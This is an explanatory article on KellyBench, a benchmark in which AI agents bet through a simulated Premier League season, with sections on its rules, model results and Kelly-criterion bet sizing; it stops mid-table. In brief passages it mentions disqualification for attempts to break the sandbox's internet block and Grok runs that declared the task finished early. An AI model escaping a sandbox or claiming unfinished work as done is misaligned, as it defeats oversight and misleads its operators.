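# Bet sizing, bankroll management and ruin in KellyBench agents

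## The simulated season, its betting rules and its results

KellyBench tests how AI agents bet over a long period under uncertainty. An agent is a language model, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software tools that let it write and run programs and take many actions in a row. The AI company General Reasoning released the test in April 2026. Each agent starts with £220 and bets its way through a simulation of the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, the top division of English football. It is told to make the money grow as much as possible over the long term. The test is named after the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that the Bell Labs researcher John L. Kelly Jr. published in 1956.

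An agent's bankroll is the money it has left to bet with, and its stake is the amount it places on one bet. A run, which General Reasoning calls a seed, is one agent's pass through the whole simulated season. In the main results, five models made five runs each. Every model lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in ruin, with a bankroll of zero.

In KellyBench, an agent must estimate how likely each outcome is and decide how much to stake on that estimate. A run can fail at either task, so readers need to know the rules to understand the results.

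### What an agent could do

The season lasts about 120 matchdays, where a matchday is any date with at least one fixture. A Premier League season has 380 matches, so there are about three per matchday on average. The first matchday, 11 August 2023, had one match, and the second was the next day.

On each matchday the agent looks up the fixtures and odds, places its bets, and gives the command to move on. The simulation then settles all the day's bets together, so winnings from an early match cannot fund a bet on a later one that day. It also reports the wins, losses, new bankroll and date of the next matchday.

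The agent can place five kinds of bet: home win, draw, away win, over 2.5 goals and under 2.5 goals. An "over 2.5" bet wins if the teams score three or more goals between them, and an "under 2.5" bet wins if they score two or fewer. Goal bets are available only where the data include odds for them. The agent may place several bets on the same match. Each stake can be any positive amount up to the whole of the current bankroll, and is deducted as soon as the agent places the bet. The agent cannot borrow, so it can lose its whole bankroll but can never owe money.

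An agent must place at least one bet each matchday before the simulation moves on. A penny was enough, and one run by the model Kimi K2.5 continued for a time on bets of a tenth of a penny. An agent that bet a penny on each of 120 matchdays and lost every time would be down £1.20, or about 0.5% of its starting money. An agent that found nothing worth backing could therefore have finished the season with almost all its money.

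The agent makes its forecasts in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where it can run code and save files. The sandbox holds historical data going back to 1993, including detailed match statistics, team line-ups and past odds. After every matchday, the simulation adds the latest results and player statistics. The agent can use these to retrain its prediction model, meaning to fit it again with the matches played since the last fit, but the rules don't require this.

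The sandbox has no internet access because the real results of the season are easy to find online. An agent that tries three times to get through the block is disqualified and loses its bankroll. It is harder to stop a model from remembering the results, which is possible because the season ended before the training cutoff of every tested model. General Reasoning therefore told the agents to bet by a consistent set of rules and never on intuition, and threatened to ban any agent that disobeyed and take its bankroll. Before the opening match, one GPT-5.4 agent noted in its reasoning that it knew the actual score, a 3–0 away win, but then used the recommendations of its statistical model.

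A run takes between 500 and 1,000 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or placing a bet. These calls produce more text than a model can comfortably handle at once, so the agents worked inside a program called ReSum, which summarizes earlier steps. General Reasoning set every model to its largest reasoning budget. One run of a model at the level of GPT-5.4 cost about $2,000, which the company gives as a reason for testing a single season.

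### Odds, implied probability and the bookmaker's margin

KellyBench quotes decimal odds, which are the amount a winning bet pays back per pound staked, including the stake. The opening match of the season, Burnley against Manchester City, had odds of 8.0 for a Burnley win, 5.5 for a draw and 1.33 for a City win. A £10 bet on Burnley would have paid back £80 if it won, a profit of £70. The same bet on City would have paid back £13.30, a profit of £3.30.

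The implied probability of a bet is one divided by its decimal odds. It is the chance of winning at which the bet breaks even on average. For Burnley it is 1/8.0, or 12.5%, so a bet on Burnley makes money on average only if the team's chance of winning is higher than that.

The three outcomes of a match cover every possibility, so their true probabilities add up to 100%. The implied probabilities add up to more, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. The following figures are calculated from the quoted odds.

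| Outcome | Decimal odds | Implied probability | Rescaled to sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.0 | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 17.2% |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Total | | 105.9% | 100% |

The margin on this market is 5.9%. The goals market for the same match, with odds of 1.67 for over 2.5 and 2.2 for under 2.5, has a margin of 5.3%, which is also typical of KellyBench as a whole. Margins among the bookmakers whose odds were available ranged from about 2% to 7%, and General Reasoning chose odds from the middle of that range.

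Rescaling removes the margin by dividing each implied probability by the sum of them all. This gives a rough estimate of the market's probabilities, assuming the bookmaker has spread the margin evenly over the outcomes. The gap between the last two columns is how far an outcome's true probability must exceed the market's estimate for a bet to break even. The market gives Burnley an 11.8% chance, for example, but a bet on Burnley only breaks even at 12.5%. An agent whose probabilities match the market's should therefore expect to lose money on every kind of bet.

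At a margin of 5.3%, a bettor who knows no more than the market loses about 5p on average for every pound staked. These losses add up over a season because the bettor stakes the same money repeatedly. If such a bettor places 200 bets one after another, each with 5% of the current bankroll, the expected final bankroll is about 60% of the starting amount. An agent in KellyBench can therefore make large losses even with ordinary forecasts, if it bets often enough and with large enough stakes.

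The agents bet at closing odds, the last prices offered before kick-off. These odds usually reflect late news, such as team line-ups or an injury to an important player. The agents had no access to that news for the match they were betting on, so some of the bets that their models rated as good value may have looked that way only because the bookmaker had more information.

### The reward and the two money scales

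After each matchday the agent receives a numerical reward equal to its log growth, the change in the natural logarithm of the bankroll. If the bankroll is *B*ₜ before the bets settle and *B*ₜ₊₁ afterwards, the reward is

ln(*B*ₜ₊₁ / *B*ₜ).

On the opening matchday of one run, Claude Opus 4.6 staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on the draw and £5 on under 2.5 goals. All three bets lost, and the bankroll fell from £220 to £192. That gives a reward of ln(192/220), or about −0.136.

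Over the season, rewards of this kind add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the starting one. Doubling the bankroll adds 0.693 and halving it subtracts 0.693, so the two cancel. The logarithm falls without limit as the bankroll approaches zero and is minus infinity at zero, so no later gain could make up for ruin, even if the agent could still bet.

The published results mostly use a simpler measure, the return, which is the percentage change in the bankroll from the start of the season to the end. Averaging returns penalizes reckless betting less than averaging log growth does. If one run doubles its money and another halves it, their mean return is +25%, but their mean log growth is zero. Ruin counts as −100% in an average of returns, and a lucky run can offset part of it.

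Each agent started with £220, but General Reasoning often presents the results as if the starting bankroll had been £100,000, which multiplies every amount by about 454.5. On that scale, the £28 that Claude Opus 4.6 lost on the opening day becomes roughly £12,700, and a penny bet becomes about £4.55. Percentages are the same on both scales.

### Results for the five main models

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two from Chinese companies, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

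| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Mean number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, one each by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, every model lost far more than the roughly 0.5% an agent would have lost by placing a losing penny bet every matchday. The best human strategy that General Reasoning tried for comparison made 5.1%.

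Runs of the same model differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro's mean of −66.0% combines three bankruptcies, a loss of 63.6% and the second most profitable run of all. GPT-5.4's mean also depends heavily on one run; by calculation, its other four averaged −18.4%. The order of the top two models should carry little weight, since General Reasoning found no statistically significant difference between their growth rates. Both finished much further ahead of the models at the bottom of the table, which account for all six cases of ruin.

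General Reasoning's commentary on individual models contradicts this table twice. General Reasoning says Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to avoid ruin, but also reports that no GPT-5.4 run went bankrupt. It also calls Gemini's +33.7% the best run in the benchmark, although GPT-5.4 reached +34.1%. The table is probably more reliable on both points.

GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets, fewer than the roughly 120 that the one-bet rule would require of an agent that finished the season, so the count probably leaves out some of the token bets that agents placed only to move on. The number of bets also doesn't predict the size of the loss. Kimi K2.5 placed fewer bets than Claude Opus 4.6 but lost about eight times as much in percentage terms, which suggests that the quality of the bets and the size of the stakes explain the difference. General Reasoning attributes most of the losses to forecasts that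 were worse than the market's, and says that poor risk management often deepened them.

### The first release and the revised results

KellyBench's results have been published in two versions. The first covered eight models with three runs each, and GPT-5.4's mean return was −13.6%. The revised version, used in the table above, covers five models with five runs each, and GPT-5.4's mean return is −7.9%. Press reports use the figures from the first version.

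General Reasoning added runs to make comparisons between models more reliable, and removed three models that could not dependably complete the season: Arcee Trinity, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview. In two of Trinity's three runs, the agent placed no bets because it failed to find the betting tools or to use them correctly. In two of Grok's runs, the agent got stuck in loops and declared the task finished before the season ended, and in the third it went bankrupt. Leaving these models out makes the averages easier to interpret, because a return of zero from an agent that never placed a bet does not measure its judgement of risk. The revised results therefore describe only models that could operate the simulation reasonably well, and even some of those had trouble with it.

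GPT-5.4's reported average loss shrank by more than a third when the number of runs rose from three to five, which shows how little three runs can settle. If the five runs include the original three, the averages imply that the two new ones roughly broke even combined.

### Later models

In General Reasoning's June 2026 figures for newer models, GLM 5.2 lost about 30%, Kimi K2.6 lost about 60%, and two Mistral models lost 78% and 99%. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6 did better than their predecessors in the table, GLM-5 at −51.6% and Kimi K2.5 at −89.6%. The improvement may be real, but individual runs of GLM-5 ranged from −14.3% to −100%, so GLM's gain of about 20 points between averages could easily be luck.

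Much stronger models have come out since those in the main results. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. GPT-5.4 Pro, a different version from the GPT-5.4 in KellyBench, scored 158.6 on the index in March 2026, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 with 162.5 in June. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, now lead the index.

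The KellyBench figures above include none of these newer leading models, and a higher index score is weak evidence of how they would bet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

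## How the Kelly criterion sets a stake

The Kelly criterion uses a bet's probability of winning and the odds on offer to set the stake as a share of the bankroll. If the probability is right, that share gives the highest expected log growth. KellyBench's reward is also log growth, so the criterion is a natural standard for judging the agents' stakes.

### Why repeated betting leads to log growth

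*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) derives the rule from a problem in communication theory. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before they become common knowledge. The teams are equally matched, and the gambler can bet at even money (decimal odds of 2.0). If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything and double the bankroll with each bet. If it is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest expected bankroll, but the gambler loses the whole bankroll at the first wrong message.

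Suppose the gambler wins 55% of the time and stakes everything on ten bets in a row. The expected final bankroll is 2.6 times the starting one. That average comes entirely from a 1-in-400 chance of winning all ten bets and holding 1,024 times the starting money; otherwise, the gambler ends with nothing. Making the smallest possible bets instead minimizes the chance of ruin but also the expected gain, as Thorp (2006) points out in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. Thorp is the mathematician who first put Kelly's rule into practice, at the blackjack table.

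Kelly's solution was to stake a fixed fraction of the current bankroll each time. Let *o* be the decimal odds and *f* the fraction staked. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + (*o* − 1)*f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. If the bankroll starts at *B*₀, then after *W* wins and *L* losses it is

*B*₀ × (1 + (*o* − 1)*f*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L*.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term for each bet. By the law of large numbers, the average log growth per bet approaches its expected value as the number of bets increases. If two gamblers bet on the same games at different fixed fractions, the one with the higher expected log growth will, with probability one, eventually get ahead and stay ahead.

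Kelly stressed that this argument depends on the gambler reinvesting his winnings, not on how much he values money. He described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected return, because his winnings add up instead of multiplying.

### The formula for one bet

If *p* is the chance of winning, the expected log growth from a single bet is

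*g*(*f*) = *p* · ln(1 + (*o* − 1)*f*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *f*).

At the best stake, a slight increase neither raises nor lowers *g*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p*(*o* − 1) / (1 + (*o* − 1)*f*) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*).

The left side is what a slightly larger stake adds to expected log growth through the winning case, and the right side is what it takes away through the losing case. As the stake rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so *g* has only one peak. Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves *p* · *o* − 1 = (*o* − 1)*f*, and so the Kelly stake is

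*f** = (*p* · *o* − 1) / (*o* − 1).

The top of the fraction is the edge, the expected profit per pound staked, and the bottom is the profit per pound if the bet wins. Gamblers therefore remember the rule as "edge over odds". *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the same formula in slightly different notation.

For a 55% chance at odds of 2.0, the edge is 0.55 × 2.0 − 1, or 10%. A winning pound earns a pound of profit, so the Kelly stake is 0.10 / 1.00, or 10% of the bankroll. A bookmaker's margin of 5.3% on a market with two equally likely outcomes lowers the odds from 2.0 to about 1.90. The edge on the same 55% chance falls to 4.5%, and the Kelly stake to 0.045 / 0.90, or 5%. The best available log growth drops by more than three quarters, from 0.0050 to 0.0011 per bet. A bettor who ignored the margin and kept staking 10% would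 have a growth rate of almost exactly zero.

If *p* · *o* is less than one, the bettor has no edge, and any positive stake lowers expected log growth. The formula gives a negative stake, which would mean taking the bookmaker's side of the bet. Agents in KellyBench cannot do that, so the right stake is zero. Ziemba and MacLean state the same rule in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, and Kelly proved that a gambler should place no bets on an event with several outcomes if none of them offers an edge. An agent whose probabilities match the market's should therefore stake nothing on any match in the season, apart from the compulsory token bets.

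Thorp analysed a similar obligation in blackjack, where a player often has to make small "waiting bets" on bad hands to stay at the table for the good ones. In his example, half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and the other half a 49% chance, all at even money. A small, fixed waiting bet loses a little money on average but leaves the best stake on a good hand at 2% of the bankroll. If the stake on bad hands must instead be a third of the stake on good ones, the best stake on good hands falls to 1.2%. If the two must be equal, the player has no edge overall and should stake nothing. This gives a KellyBench agent a reason to make its compulsory bets as small as possible and to size them separately from the bets where it thinks it has an edge.

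### The growth curve and overbetting

The table shows calculated results at different stakes for a bettor with a true 55% chance of winning each bet at odds of 2.0. The typical result assumes that the bettor wins exactly 110 of 200 bets, the median outcome.

| Stake per bet | Log growth per bet | Typical bankroll after 200 bets, from £220 | Mean bankroll after 200 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.0022 | £341 | £362 |
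| 5% | 0.0038 | £466 | £597 |
| 10% (Kelly) | 0.0050 | £599 | £1,610 |
| 20% | −0.0001 | £214 | £11,500 |
| 30% | −0.0162 | £9 | £81,300 |

Growth peaks at the Kelly stake, falls to about zero at twice that stake, and is negative at anything larger. The bettor in the bottom row has a 10% edge on every bet but still typically loses 96% of the money. The mean in that row is very large because a few very lucky runs pull it up.

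The typical bankroll falls because a percentage gain doesn't make up for an equal percentage loss. At a 30% stake, a win followed by a loss multiplies the bankroll by 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91. At a 10% stake, the same results multiply it by 0.99. The loss from these swings grows roughly with the square of the stake, while the gain from the edge grows only in proportion to the stake, so the loss exceeds the gain once the stake is large enough.

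According to Thorp, the sign of the growth rate determines what happens to the bankroll over an unlimited number of bets. If the rate is positive, the bankroll eventually passes any level and stays above it. If it is negative, the bankroll shrinks towards zero, though it never reaches zero if the bettor always stakes a fixed fraction. If the rate is zero, the bankroll swings between very high and very low values indefinitely. In Thorp's example of an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 6% of the bankroll, and the growth rate falls to zero at a stake of just under 12%.

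Staking more than the Kelly amount is called overbetting. Ziemba and MacLean conclude that overbetting is never advisable, because above the Kelly stake both growth and security decline. In the table's example, a bettor staking 15% would have lower growth and larger swings than one staking 10%. Staking less than the Kelly amount gives up some growth in exchange for lower risk.

A bankroll grows slowly even when the bettor has a real advantage. Thorp calculates that a bettor who wins 53% of the time and stakes the ideal 6% needs about 385 bets to double the bankroll. None of the five main models in KellyBench averaged that many bets per run.

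### Fractional Kelly

Many people who use the rule stake only part of the Kelly amount, such as a half or a quarter, which is called fractional Kelly. Thorp shows that, when the edge is small, staking a fraction *c* of the Kelly amount keeps a share *c*(2 − *c*) of the maximum growth and multiplies the standard deviation of log growth by *c*. Half Kelly therefore keeps 75% of the growth with half the standard deviation, and quarter Kelly keeps about 44% with a quarter of it. The rows for 5% and 2.5% in the table follow this pattern.

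The losses along the way make the case for staking less clearer. Under the same approximation, a full Kelly bettor's bankroll has a 50% chance of falling to half its starting level at some point and a 10% chance of falling to a tenth. Calculated from Thorp's formulas, the chance of ever falling to half is 12.5% with half Kelly and 0.8% with quarter Kelly. Thorp found that most cautious gamblers and investors were uncomfortable with how often full Kelly led to large losses, and preferred to bet less. A smaller stake also leaves a margin of safety if the bettor has overestimated the edge.

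MacLean, Thorp and Ziemba (2011), who all advocate the Kelly criterion, list its strengths and weaknesses in *Good and Bad Properties of the Kelly Criterion*. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, includes among its good properties that it reaches large goals in the least time in the long run and that it maximizes the median outcome. Its main bad property is that it can call for very large bets when an opportunity looks favourable. For example, with a 99% chance of winning at even money, the Kelly stake is 98% of the bankroll.

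Ziemba illustrates both sides with a simulation he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. A bettor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, at odds between 2.0 and 6.0. The simulation repeats this 1,000 times.

| Result | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that finished ahead | 870 of 1,000 | 954 of 1,000 |
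| Runs that finished above $500 | 916 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| Runs that finished above $100,000 | 166 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |

Half Kelly eliminated nearly all of the very large gains and cut the median result by more than half, but it also reduced the share of losing runs from 13% to about 5%. The worst full Kelly run lost 98% of its money even though the bettor had a large, real advantage on every bet and sized every stake correctly.

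An edge of 14% is also far larger than most successful bettors find. Thorp's sports betting system, which he tested with $50,000 in 1994, had a typical edge of about 6%. *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* (Whelan, 2023) cites reports that StarLizard, a professional betting firm, looks for average profits of 1% to 3% on its bets. By calculation, a bettor with a 3% edge at even money who made 200 full Kelly bets would typically grow the bankroll by about 9%.

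### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the Kelly criterion for decades, including in a 1979 paper. His main point was that the Kelly stake maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility (the value they place on different amounts of money) is the logarithm of their wealth. For such a person, doubling the bankroll is as good as halving it is bad. Other people may reasonably care more or less about avoiding losses, so the best stake for them is different.

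In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson described three investors who can put money into a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents, with equal probability. Dick has logarithmic utility and puts in half his money, which is the Kelly amount. Harriet is more cautious and puts in two ninths. Tom is bolder and puts in everything. If Harriet copies Dick, she is worse off by her own standards, however many times she repeats the investment. Samuelson also pointed out that no run of bets is long enough to guarantee the Kelly bettor a good result, which the $18 outcome in the simulation illustrates.

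Ziemba accepts both points as theoretically correct. He replies that no rule could maximize every possible utility function, and that the justification for Kelly's rule is long-run growth. He draws on Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who showed that, with probability one, the investor with the higher expected log growth is always ahead from some point on. Markowitz thought it fair to call this doing better "in the long run", but added that it doesn't oblige an investor with a limited lifetime and bills to pay to follow the rule.

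Kelly staking can also take a very long time to pull ahead of other stakes. In one of Thorp's examples, the chance of winning is 51% at even money, so the Kelly stake is 2% of the bankroll. After 10,000 bets, a bettor who staked 2% has an advantage of only half a standard deviation over one who staked 1% or 3%, which works out to about a 69% chance of being ahead. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best policy depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune.

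Samuelson's objection is a good reason not to treat the Kelly stake as correct for everyone, and it explains why a cautious person might choose half Kelly even with perfectly reliable probabilities. The objection has less force in KellyBench, despite the short season, because the designers chose a preference when they made log growth the reward. The ranking by mean return implies a different preference, since an agent that cared only about expected return would stake everything whenever it had an edge.

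Whelan shows that fractional Kelly is often a poor approximation for people with other attitudes to risk, though some writers treat it as exact. The right stake for someone twice as averse to risk isn't simply half as large, because the adjustment also depends on the odds and the probability. Harriet's two ninths, for instance, is a little less than half of Dick's stake.

### Several bets at once

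The formula above assumes that the bettor places one bet, sees the result, and then sizes the next bet from the new bankroll. In KellyBench, all of a matchday's bets settle together, so an agent that applies the formula separately to each one can stake too much in total.

Thorp calculates that for two independent even-money bets with the same edge, *m*, the best stake on each is *m* / (1 + *m*²), compared with *m* for a bet on its own. If each bet has a 55% chance of winning, this is 9.9% each instead of 10%. In his own betting, Thorp usually placed between five and fifteen bets a day, mostly on different games, and found that the right stakes were only moderately smaller than those given by the single-bet formula.

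The problem becomes serious when the separate stakes add up to most of the bankroll. Ten independent bets like these, at 10% each, would use all of it. The chance that all ten lose and leave the bettor with nothing is about 1 in 2,900, and even this small chance of ruin makes the expected log growth minus infinity. The stakes that maximize growth are about 9% each, which leaves about a tenth of the bankroll in reserve. Fractional Kelly largely avoids the problem, because ten quarter Kelly stakes of 2.5% use only a quarter of the bankroll.

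Bets that tend to win and lose together need a larger reduction. If two bets always have the same result, they amount to a single bet, so the bettor should split the 10% into 5% on each.

### Two outcomes of the same match

A home win and a draw in the same match are mutually exclusive, so a bet on one can pay when a bet on the other loses. Because each bet partly insures the other, applying the formula to each separately gives stakes that are too small for a bettor whose probabilities are right.

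Kelly gave a method for this situation, including the effect of a bookmaker's margin. It works in steps:

1. Multiply each outcome's probability by its decimal odds, and rank the outcomes from the highest result to the lowest.
2. Add outcomes to the list of bets one at a time. After each addition, calculate the reserve, *b*, which is one minus the total probability of the listed outcomes, divided by one minus the total of their implied probabilities.
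3. Stop when the next outcome's probability times odds is no higher than the reserve.
4. Stake *p* − *b*/*o* on each listed outcome, and keep the share *b* of the bankroll unstaked.

The opening match of the season shows how much difference this can make. Claude Opus 4.6 used a model that gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, compared with the market's estimate of about 12%. The stakes below are full Kelly stakes calculated from the model's probabilities.

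| Outcome | Model's probability | Decimal odds | Probability × odds | Stake from separate formulas | Stake from Kelly's joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 40.1% | 8.0 | 3.21 | 31.5% | 34.1% |
| Draw | 26.9% | 5.5 | 1.48 | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Manchester City win | 33.0% | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | | 42.2% | 52.4% |

The agent used the separate formulas and staked a quarter of each result, £23 across the two bets. A quarter of the joint stakes would have been about £29. City won, so the joint method, though better, would have lost more money. It finds the best stakes for the given probabilities, which were probably very inaccurate here.

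The joint method can include a bet that the bettor expects to lose money on. In *On Optimal Betting Strategies With Multiple Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2025), Whelan gives an example with three outcomes that the bettor considers equally likely. The odds are about 7.2 on one outcome, which looks very generous, and about 2.9 on another, which is slightly too low to break even. The best plan is to stake 24% of the bankroll on the generous bet and 11% on the slightly unfavourable one. The smaller bet helps because it pays out in a case where the larger one loses. This plan raises the typical growth from 12.8% to 14.3%. Whelan advises bettors who face several mutually exclusive outcomes not to apply the two-outcome rule to each bet separately.

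Whelan also warns that the joint method is more aggressive, so it loses more money when the bettor has no real edge. In one of his simulations of five-outcome events, bettors who wrongly disagreed with accurate odds lost 26% of their wealth over a year of weekly betting with the joint method, and about half that with separate formulas.

The agent's third bet on the opening match, £5 on under 2.5 goals, overlaps with its bet on the draw. The two tend to win together, since 0–0 and 1–1 are both draws with fewer than three goals, so sizing each bet separately stakes too much on the pair. *Kelly criterion and fractional Kelly strategy for non-mutually exclusive bets* (Jacot and Mochkovitch, 2023) extends the Kelly criterion to overlapping bets. To size them, an agent needs the probability of every combination of result and goal total. A model that predicts scorelines provides these probabilities,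 but separate models for results and goals don't.

### What a flat percentage assumes

A simpler approach is to stake the same percentage of the bankroll on every bet. Grady and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's runs mostly did this, with stakes of 4% to 8%. The stake then changes with the size of the bankroll but not with the edge or the odds.

Rearranging the Kelly formula gives the probability at which a particular stake is exactly right:

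*p* = (1 + *f*(*o* − 1)) / *o*.

The edge at that probability is *f*(*o* − 1), so the bettor who always stakes 8% acts as if the edge grows in proportion to the profit on a winning bet. The table gives calculated figures for four odds.

| Decimal odds | Break-even chance | Chance at which 8% is the Kelly stake | Edge at that chance | Kelly stake if the edge is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 75.2% | 77.2% | 2.6% | 24.2% |
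| 2.0 | 50% | 54% | 8% | 8% |
| 5.0 | 20% | 26.4% | 32% | 2% |
| 10.0 | 10% | 17.2% | 72% | 0.9% |

An 8% stake on a strong favourite at 1.33 is justified if the true chance of winning is slightly higher than the odds imply. For a longshot at 10.0, the true chance has to be about 17%, nearly double the roughly 9.5% implied by the odds after rescaling. Edges that large should be very rare in a market as closely watched as the Premier League. A flat stake that is reasonable at short odds is therefore usually too large for longshots.

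A bettor who stakes 8% of the bankroll on an 8% edge at odds of 10.0 is betting nine times the Kelly amount. The expected log growth is −0.016 per bet, so the bankroll tends to shrink even though every bet has a positive expected profit. At odds of 2.0, the Kelly stake for the same edge would be 8%.

GPT-5.4's most profitable run used flat stakes of 8% of its bankroll, and much of its late-season recovery came from one such bet. The agent staked £8.64, which implies a bankroll of £108, at odds of 10.0 on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa. The bet won and paid back £86.40. By the Kelly formula, the stake was too large unless the true chance of winning was at least 17%, and a single win is not enough evidence that it was.

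## When the estimated edge is wrong

If a bettor's estimated probability is much too high, the Kelly formula gives a stake that is much too large. This happened in the season's opening match, Burnley against Manchester City, where an agent applied the formula correctly and still placed a very poor bet.

### Claude Opus 4.6's opening day

Before the season began, one Claude Opus 4.6 run trained a prediction model on ten seasons of past matches and wrote a script that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount on bets that looked like good value. Burnley had just been promoted, and City were the reigning champions. The edges and Kelly stakes in this table are calculated from the model's probabilities.

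| Bet | Model's probability | Decimal odds | Edge | Kelly stake | Quarter Kelly, from £220 | Stake placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 40.1% | 8.0 | 221% | 31.5% | £17.35 | £17 |
| Draw | 26.9% | 5.5 | 48% | 10.7% | £5.86 | £6 |
| Under 2.5 goals | 49.5% | 2.2 | 9% | 7.4% | £4.08 | £5 |

The first two stakes are the formula's results, rounded to the nearest pound. The third should have been £4. The extra pound probably comes from a minimum stake, since Grady and colleagues report that floors of £2 to £5 set many of Opus's stakes. City won, and the agent lost £28 on the three bets, or 12.7% of its bankroll.

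The main fault was in the model's probabilities. They gave City only a 33.0% chance of winning, which would have suited a match between two ordinary teams. The agent later concluded that home advantage dominated its model, and rebuilt the model.

Grady and colleagues call this run Opus's best in one place, with a return of −0.2%, but elsewhere they report its return as −0.3% and the best run's as +21.5%. The second account matches their results table.

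One lost bet doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, so the next table gives the Burnley bet's calculated expected log growth for three possible values of Burnley's true chance. The lowest of these chances is the market's estimate after rescaling.

| Burnley's true chance | Full Kelly (31.5% of bankroll) | Quarter Kelly (7.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40.1% (the model's estimate) | +0.24 | +0.13 |
| 20% | −0.07 | +0.02 |
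| 11.8% (the market's estimate) | −0.20 | −0.02 |

If the market was right, the full Kelly stake was equivalent to giving up 18% of the bankroll on a single bet, and the quarter Kelly stake to giving up 2%, which is about nine tenths less. The best stake was still zero, because at an 11.8% chance of winning and odds of 8.0 the bettor loses 5.5p per pound staked on average.

Fractional Kelly helps most in the middle row, which assumes Burnley's true chance was 20%. The bet then has a large positive edge, and the ideal stake is 8.6% of the bankroll. Quarter Kelly stakes close to that. Full Kelly stakes nearly four times the ideal amount and shrinks the bankroll despite the edge.

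### How much error a bettor can survive

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a formula for growth when the bettor's estimate differs from the truth. It applies to small bets at even money. If the true edge is *e* and the bettor stakes the Kelly amount for an estimated edge *ê*, log growth per bet is approximately

*e* · *ê* − *ê*²/2.

Rearranging this gives ½[*e*² − (*ê* − *e*)²], so the bankroll grows only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the edge. If a bettor with a true edge of 4% estimates it at 8%, the bankroll doesn't grow. If they estimate it at 12%, they lose money over time.

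A bettor who overestimates an edge can lose most of the bankroll, while one who underestimates it will, at worst, skip a good bet and earn nothing.

By the same approximation, a half Kelly bettor still has positive growth if the estimated edge is less than four times the true one, and a quarter Kelly bettor if it is less than eight times. These limits apply only when the true edge is positive, and a KellyBench agent with no special knowledge has an edge of about −5%.

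### Growth and log loss

Grady and colleagues give a more general identity that connects growth to the quality of a forecast. It assumes fair odds, meaning odds with no bookmaker's margin. If the market gives an outcome probability *q*, its fair odds are 1/*q*. The Kelly bettor divides the whole bankroll among the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, *p*, so when an outcome occurs, the bankroll is multiplied by *p*/*q*. Averaging the logarithm over the true probabilities, *p**, gives the expected growth:

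*g* = Σ *p** ln(*p*/*q*) = D(*p** ‖ *q*) − D(*p** ‖ *p*).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(*p** ‖ *q*) = Σ *p** ln(*p**/*q*), measures how far the probabilities *q* are from the true probabilities *p**. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Growth therefore equals the market's divergence from the truth minus the bettor's, so a bettor who disagrees with the market gains only by being closer to the truth.

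Nobody knows the true probabilities of a football match, but forecasters' log losses can be used instead. For one match, log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurred, so a confident error produces a high log loss. On Burnley against City, the agent's model scored −ln 0.330, or 1.11, and the market scored −ln 0.710, or 0.34, a gap of 0.77. At fair odds, a bettor following the model would have been left with 0.330/0.710, or 46%, of the bankroll, which is a log growth of −0.77. Log growth at fair odds always equals the market's log loss minus the model's, and over many matches the average gap estimates the difference between the divergences.

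Grady and colleagues calculated the gap for the bets that each model placed.

| Model | Model's log loss minus the market's | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
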